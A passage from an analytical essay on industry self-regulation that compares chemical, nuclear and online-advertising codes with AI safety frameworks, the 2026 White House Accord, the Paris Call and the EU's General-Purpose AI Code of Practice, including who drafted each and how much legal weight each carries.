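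The code also addresses an easier problem than the TCF. Wilson Sonsini's *Belgian DPA Approves Code of Conduct for the Cloud Industry* (2021) notes that the code excludes consumer services and any data use for which the cloud company is a controller. The typical customer is therefore another business, which can ask for documents before signing a contract and can choose another provider. Someone reading a news site has no contract with the hundreds of vendors listed in its consent banner.

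### Responsible Care: what members did when nobody checked

Unlike the cloud code, the chemical industry's programme has an outside measurement of what its members did. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

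Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not set the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of the association's board members described this approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

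*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others and a simple total of pounds would have been misleading. Each weight was the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report after a spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

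They also had to avoid penalising companies for being large or for making products that are dirty to produce. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, put on a standard scale. A company's score was the average over its plants, weighted by production. The test was then an equation for each company's improvement from one year to the next:

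improvement = effect of size, sector and other characteristics + δ × membership + error

Membership is 1 for companies in Responsible Care and 0 for the rest. If the programme worked, δ should be positive.

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. When King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies, the effect was no longer significant. But this stricter test had little relevant data, since only companies that joined or left during the period could be used to estimate the effect of membership. King and Lenox sensibly put more trust in the finding that members did not outperform non-members than in the finding that they did worse.

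The result is easy to miss in the raw totals because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, which the association could truthfully have advertised. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

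Companies that polluted more than similar competitors were also more likely to be members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, in which poor performers join a code because membership makes them look like everyone else. It also discusses moral hazard, in which companies sign and then skimp on the work. Both problems arise easily when nobody checks on members.

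The study's equations explained only a small part of the variation between companies, because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data leave out accidents and worker safety, which the codes also covered.

### INPO: inspectors, insurers and a regulator

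Nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A second serious accident at any nuclear plant could have closed all of them. The head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives in a speech, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." That speech gave Rees the title for *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of what followed. His publisher describes the book as an account of the "surprising success of self-regulation".

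The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns.

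Inspection of this kind is expensive. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or $1.5 million per site, and all the TCF's vendors together pay roughly the per-site amount in a year. Nuclear plants justify more spending than advertising companies, and INPO's budget also covered training, but the TCF's fees are too low to fund anything like these inspections.

Every site received a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 companies in a private room, and those whose sites had a 4 had to explain themselves on the spot. One chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment". A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, although INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

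Besides embarrassment, companies faced pressure from their insurer and their regulator. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. It also required companies to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left. INPO met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can order a plant to close, and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

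The best-known case shows how much INPO depended on that agency. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious faults at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, without much success. Then the federal agency shut the plant down. When the owner proposed a plan to reopen, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had found the problem and helped remove the people responsible, but their removal took more than three years and a government order.

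INPO also came to limit who could see its reports. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, recount that it first sent them to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees noticed that the inspectors were then "pulling their punches", because chief executives feared what the reports might do to them. INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says that discussions became franker. The drawback is that the public has to trust INPO and the federal agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticized both for not inspecting rigorously enough and has questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

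The safety record did improve. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. Adverse selection would produce the opposite. American reactors generated less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, partly because they broke down less often.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear company belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare. The federal agency also changed its oversight after the accident. Companies merged, and the number of plant operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25. State regulators and new electricity markets began to reward owners for keeping reactors running. Taylor and Wolak still consider INPO a major factor, which is plausible, but the case for it is less rigorous than the case against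 Responsible Care, where King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Judged only by the chemical industry's total emissions, Responsible Care would have looked like a success too.

### A disinformation code that moved under a law

The EU's disinformation code began much like Responsible Care. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary code that included promises to label political advertisements and act against fake accounts. They reported on their own progress, and nobody could fine them for breaking a promise. In a September 2020 assessment, the European Commission found that the companies applied the code unevenly across services and countries and lacked common definitions. The Commission also blamed the inherent limits of self-regulation.

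A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and more detailed reporting, but each company still chose which commitments to accept. Twitter withdrew altogether in May 2023, and no inspector or insurer could penalize it for leaving.

On 1 July 2025 the text became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law already required the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, which now also covers any commitments they have made under the code. Joining is still voluntary, and breaking a commitment is not in itself an offence. But if a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may take that into account when deciding whether it has broken the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also a voluntary text attached to a binding regulation.

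The evidence of results is the weakest part of this case. Platforms have published figures such as the number of accounts they removed, but a high number can reflect good enforcement or just many fake accounts. Neither version of the voluntary code came with data comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

| Code | Who checks | What an offender risks | Measured result |
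|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | A separate, accredited company, paid by those it monitors | A reprimand, publicity or loss of verification | More than 1,750 adherent services; the monitor's reviews give no figures for breaches |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Each company checks itself | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Members cut toxic emissions no faster than non-members |
| INPO | Its own inspectors and staff from other plants | Low grades before peers, higher premiums, referral to the federal regulator | Fewer unplanned outages, with several possible causes |
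| EU disinformation code, 2018 to mid-2025 | Each company reports on itself | Bad publicity | Mostly the companies' own activity figures |
| EU disinformation code, since July 2025 | Independent auditors, paid by the platforms | Audit findings that reach the regulator | Too early to judge |

A severe penalty in the rules seems to matter less than having someone who is likely to find a breach and willing to act on it. Responsible Care could expel members, just as the TCF could. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have less reason than fellow members to spare a company that breaks the rules, but they can do little without information. King and Lenox could carry out their own study only because a federal law made factories report their emissions.

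Not everyone agrees that sanctions are decisive. Taylor and Wolak report general agreement that INPO succeeded mainly because chief executives were involved. The National Commission cites an analysis that credits peer pressure, more than formal penalties, for the success of Responsible Care. But the emissions data show little success, at least for the 1990s. Chemical executives also met and urged one another to improve, but they had only each company's assessment of itself, while nuclear executives saw grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks in the plant. Peer pressure probably works much better when executives have reliable information about one another's performance.

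A code's results also depend on what the companies are trying to protect. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can repair a reputation by changing public opinion, even if its members' emissions stay the same. Nuclear companies shared the risk of an accident, which publicity could not have hidden.

The better codes also had a government behind them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that William Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, said any INPO for the oil industry would have to come on top of strong federal regulation. His commission's report gives two examples of voluntary schemes failing without such regulation. In 2004 the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008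 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Power companies persuaded regulators to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of ash.

These examples all support the commission's argument, but the commission chose them for that purpose. The nuclear case is also unusual. INPO's 26 member companies had fixed sites, similar technology, a shared insurer and a powerful regulator, and for much of INPO's history state-controlled prices limited competition between them. Because all these conditions were present at once, nobody can say which of them a weaker code would most need to copy. The oil industry doubted that it could copy them all, because its companies are more varied and more worried about trade secrets and competition law.

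A better test is to change one feature of a code and see what happens. Responsible Care came close to providing one. In 2002 the industry answered its critics by announcing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the industry later introduced outside checks of compliance with the standards themselves and a system for disciplining companies that fell short.

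King believes the changes helped. He cites later research that found members were more likely than before to have management systems that reduce toxic waste, and other research that found the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. The finding about management systems is encouraging, but it does not establish that members' emissions now fall faster than non-members'. Calming public fears would raise share prices even if the programme had improved nothing except the industry's image.

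## Who writes and approves today's AI safety codes?

Companies write some AI safety codes for themselves, but independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted the EU's. IAB Europe drafted the TCF with its members and approved it itself. An AI code is "industry-designed" in the same sense only if the companies that follow it also wrote it and needed no one else's approval.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

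Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards it will add if a model turns out to have them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A typical threshold is the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company promises to tighten security and strengthen barriers against misuse if tests suggest a model has reached the threshold.

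A company's staff write its safety framework, and its leadership or board approves it. Outsiders can criticise the text but cannot block it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. There is a case for the clause, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework but leaves the writing to them.

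Industry wrote these frameworks, as it did the TCF, but each has a much narrower reach. A badly chosen threshold in one developer's framework affects only that developer's models unless others copy it, whereas one vague sentence in the TCF affected hundreds of vendors.

The nearest AI equivalent of IAB Europe is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on shared practices, such as how to test for dangerous abilities and where to set thresholds, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The members pay for this work, and no public authority approves the reports.

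The reports are only advice, though. No company needs the Forum's permission to release a model, and the Forum keeps no public register of compliant companies. The courts' reasoning about IAB Europe would probably not apply to a body like this, even if AI safety had an equivalent of data protection law.

### The Seoul commitments and what followed

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

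The two governments brokered the text, but it left the companies to set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Campaigners and parliaments had no formal say.

In March 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the twenty signatories. The others faced no penalty. Still, the commitments turned a practice of three companies into something companies were expected to do. The idea began inside the industry, but the EU's code, which the industry did not write, now requires a safety framework too.

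### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drafted the newest American code. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came from a conversation at a White House state dinner in September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and then circulated a draft before a lunch with President Trump. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

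Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The accord fits on a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

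1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

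The original text set no dates or penalties. The dates came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

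The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set minimum standards and best practices, and each company will presumably adopt its own version. Nobody outside the companies has to approve the standards, so the government has less control than the Belgian authority had over IAB Europe, whose action plan needed the authority's approval.

The task force could still press for stricter rules, but that does not seem to be its purpose. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also aims to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). An executive order in June already aimed to reduce what EY's *Trump administration executive action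 alert* (2026) calls "burdensome regulation" of AI. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord's terms similarly.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If that happens, lawmakers will probably start from the companies' draft. In 2018, by contrast, IAB Europe was writing rules for obeying a law that already existed, the GDPR.

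### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*. About 50 people joined by video. The French presidency published the declaration (Élysée, 2026). It names no drafter, though the host government probably prepared most of it.

It is hard to say exactly who signed, because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies,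 omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the French and Dutch versions add "verification". One extra word in a preamble changes little in practice but suggests that people were still adjusting the text around the time of signing.

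Companies that sign the declaration promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to be able to shut a model down, even during training. They also promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. These qualifications let a company that already permits some outside testing carry on as before. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has fairly criticized the declaration as too weak, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk.

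In one passage, however, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This reverses the order in the TCF, where the industry set the standard and the authority examined it four years later. The commitment will matter only in countries whose authorities set such standards.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

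### How the EU's code came about

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most elaborate history of these codes. It covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the developers of these models. It also required the Commission's AI Office to encourage a code that explains how to meet those duties. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. IAB Europe faced no similar threat while it wrote the TCF.

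Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. The European Commission appointed thirteen experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March for written comments, which gave participants less than three weeks.

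The final version of the EU's code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes it as a voluntary framework that creates no new legal duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models.

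The member states and the Commission had to endorse the published code before it became official, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They did so within weeks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported the confirmation on 1 August, along with a complaint from the American administration that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

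Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gives the first count of signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some small companies were no longer listed, such as Accexible, which was still on the Commission's page in April. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

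Meta refused to sign the code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not follow the code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Of the three codes from 2025 and 2026, Meta signed only the accord, which its chief executive had drafted. The other companies' signatures do not show the same link between writing a code and signing it. Microsoft signed the Paris Call and the EU code but not the accord, and Google signed the accord and the EU code but not the Paris Call. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three.

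### Did companies have privileged access to the EU code?

When the Commission set up the drafting process, it announced that developers of general-purpose models would have dedicated workshops with the chairs, because those developers would have to follow the code. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that this and other features of the process favoured the industry. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes their finding that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American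 companies privileged access in the final stage, when other participants could do least about it.

In a separate complaint, campaigners alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that they were taking the case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

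The companies put pressure on the drafting of the code, which they would not have needed to do if they had controlled it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which is in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The campaigners also alleged pressure, and these documents are evidence of it.

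The chairs said that they would use stakeholders' comments to improve the text. They had published two sets of questions and answers and an explanatory guide to make the third draft easier to follow. When the final text appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Her description contradicts the charge that only companies were heard, but it does not rule out that some stakeholders had more access than others.

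Formal equality would not have removed the imbalance. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept some participants out. A large developer can assign lawyers and engineers to a long draft for three weeks, while an association of writers may have only one person to review it.

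### Two provisions, from draft to draft

Changes to the text are a better test of influence. The clearest change was to the risks a developer must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, the compulsory list had only four risks, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for "potential consideration". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the code was making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

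The final code reversed part of this change. The compulsory list still has four entries: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But a developer must now also look for other systemic risks, and consider fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole when doing so. After looking, it may conclude that its model poses none of these other risks.

The timing fits the campaigners' case, since companies had attacked the second draft as overreach and the third was narrower. But there was also a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against people. It is unclear from the drafts whether the companies' objections or the legal definition persuaded the chairs. The drafts also changed after elected politicians objected, whereas IAB Europe's drafting process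 gave politicians no such opportunity to influence the text.

The requirement for outside testing, by contrast, became stronger during drafting. The first draft contained a general request that developers let independent experts assess their models. The third draft specifically required developers, with exceptions, to obtain an external assessment before putting a model on the market, and the final code keeps this duty. Developers are exempt if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions could prove wide, but companies writing a code for themselves would probably not have included the duty in this form. The companies behind the White House Accord did promise an outside auditor, but they left the auditor's task almost entirely undefined.

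So the evidence supports the charge that developers had privileged access, but not that they dictated the result. They appear to have had more time with the drafters than anyone else and to have won some of the arguments.

### The European technical standards

The AI Act also relies on technical standards, which CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, are still drafting. The standards cover matters like risk management and the quality of training data. They are mainly for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for the most advanced models as such.

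The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and set out what they should cover. A joint committee of the two organisations drafts them. Its experts come from national standards bodies, and many work for companies. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body, and groups representing consumers and workers may take part but not vote. The national bodies then vote on the finished text. If the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law.

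This is slow, and the committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. The TCF went from the start of drafting to launch in 14 months. IAB Europe had to move quickly because the GDPR was about to take effect, and it was able to partly because nobody else had to agree.

### Which codes resemble the TCF?

| Code | Who wrote it | Who could object to the draft | Who approved it | Who joined, and who stayed out |
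|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCF, 2018 | IAB Europe and IAB Tech Lab, with member companies | Mainly companies and trade associations in the working groups | IAB Europe | 953 vendors in October 2026 |
| Company safety frameworks, since 2023 | Each company | No formal role for outsiders | The company's leadership or board | Each company binds only itself |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum and its members | The members | The Forum | Nobody signs; members may follow the advice |
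| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments with the companies | The same governments and companies | The signatories | 20 companies in the end |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Zuckerberg, reportedly with help from Huang and officials | The executives invited to sign, and officials | Trump and the signatories | Six companies; Microsoft and Amazon did not sign |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No named drafter; the French presidency hosted and published it | The governments and companies at the talks | The signatories | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list; not the US, China, Google or Meta |
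| EU code of practice, 2025 | Thirteen experts whom the Commission appointed | Nearly 1,000 participants | The Commission and the member states | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter; Meta refused |
| CEN and CENELEC standards | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies and, through them, the public | National bodies by vote, then the Commission | Unfinished; companies will not have to sign |

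The White House Accord is the closest match to the TCF. A company executive wrote the first draft, other companies in the industry agreed to it, and they will set the detailed standards among themselves. The main difference is that officials took part and the president signed, which gives the accord political weight. However, no official body has examined whether the four layers would control the risks they are meant to address.

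Company frameworks are even more the industry's own work, though each covers only one company. The Frontier Model Forum is the same kind of organisation as IAB Europe but has not written binding rules. The Seoul commitments fall in between, because governments brokered them but companies decided what they meant.

The EU code and the European standards differ from the TCF in who wrote them, so anyone who uses the Belgian case against them needs an argument that doesn't rest on authorship, such as that their drafters relied too heavily on what companies told them. The Paris Call is also a poor match because governments convened the talks and signed it, but its wording is vague, so companies decide much of what it requires.

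If independent experts had written the TCF, they could have fixed only some of its faults. They could have described the purposes for processing data more clearly and refused to allow legitimate interest as a legal basis for profiling, but the TC String would still have gone to hundreds of companies whose servers nobody could inspect.

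## Could a company follow an AI safety code and still break the law?

In the EU, a company could follow the code of practice and still break the law, because the AI Act places duties on the developer of a model and following the code is only one way to show that the developer has met them. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a company can obey the statute even if its framework has a serious gap.

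A TCF vendor that claimed a legitimate interest in profiling in 2022 was following the framework's rules, but the Belgian authority had already rejected that legal basis. The vendor could not point to any official approval of the framework either. Signatories of the EU's AI code are better placed, because the European Commission has assessed their code and found it adequate. How far this protects them depends on a few sentences in the AI Act.

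### What following the EU code gives a developer

The Act's main safety duties are broad. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. Article 53 adds duties for developers of general-purpose models more broadly, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

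Both articles let a developer "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must demonstrate, in the words of Article 55, "alternative adequate means of compliance". Following the code is therefore evidence that a developer has met its duties, but it doesn't narrow those duties. The code's list of objectives states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

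Signing the code has larger practical benefits than that sentence suggests. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. Developers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and access to their models, and should explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The Commission may also reduce a company's fine if it has carried out its commitments, and has promised some patience with signatories that don't implement everything immediately.

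This approach saves effort on both sides, but if officials mainly check whether companies follow the code, they may not notice that the code asks for too little. In 2022, the Belgian authority instead compared the framework with the law and did not examine any particular vendor. The Commission will have to do both kinds of checking.

### How a harmonised standard differs

Following a harmonised standard, like those CEN and CENELEC are drafting, will give a company more protection than following a code. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a model conforming to the standard meets the Act's obligations, "to the extent that those standards cover" them. According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

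Suppose the Commission thinks a developer did too little testing of whether its model could carry out cyberattacks. A developer that followed the code can show that it ran the tests the code describes, but it may still have to justify them as sufficient under the Act. If the developer followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to prove that the tests were insufficient. The Commission could still win, because following the standard creates only a presumption that the developer complied.

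The presumption also applies only "to the extent" that the standard covers an issue. If a standard has no rule about retesting a model after an upgrade, a company gets no presumption for its decision not to retest. If the standard expressly permits the company to skip the retest, the presumption probably does apply and the authority has to overcome it, so a bad rule protects the company more than no rule would.

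For now, the difference between the code and a harmonised standard is mostly theoretical for the largest models. The standards being drafted cover high-risk uses of AI, so a developer of a general-purpose model can rely on the code but has no harmonised standard to follow.

### What the Commission checked

The Commission published its assessment of the code on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the final text appeared. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission matched the code's twelve commitments to duties in the Act, including documentation, serious incident reporting and cybersecurity. It concluded that the code was adequate and would help apply the Act properly. Digital Policy Alert also notes that the Commission left room for later monitoring and changes. The AI Board, which represents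 the member states, made a separate assessment.

This review covered a text that no company had yet applied under the Act. The legal question was whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and a code can cover an obligation without handling it well. For example, whether the code's exemptions from external testing are harmless depends on how many developers use them, which nobody could have known in August 2025.

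Even so, the TCF went through no comparable review before its launch.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted that July, made the Commission responsible for the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendments also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never specified how general validity would have affected a company that had not signed. Without this power, the code remains a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance.

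### What happens if a code or standard proves inadequate?

The simplest remedy is to revise the code. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. But a revision binds only the companies that sign it. The Commission will invite existing signatories to do so, and they may refuse or withdraw from the code altogether. A company that refused would presumably lose the benefits of signing if the Commission no longer considered the old text adequate.

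The Commission can also replace a failed code with its own "common rules" under Article 56. It may do this if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, "or if the AI Office deems it is not adequate" after an assessment. The deadline is more naturally read as applying only to the first condition, since the same article requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes after they are finished. A company might argue that it applies to both, which would mean that the power has lapsed. No court has ruled on the question.

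Standards follow a different procedure. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards organisations decline its request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption as a standard. A company may depart from them if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

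The Commission cannot use its Article 41 power once the Official Journal refers to a standard that covers the same requirement. If a standard that companies already use has a gap, the Commission would first have to withdraw or restrict the reference under the EU's general law on standardisation. Until it did, companies could still claim the presumption. For general-purpose models, the Commission must also have requested a standard on the relevant duties before it can use Article 41. Common rules under Article 56 look like the quicker way to replace the code.

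The Belgian authority had no similar power to issue a corrected version of the TCF itself.

### California enforces what the company wrote

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Its main requirement, in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, is that developers with annual revenue above $500 million "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models.

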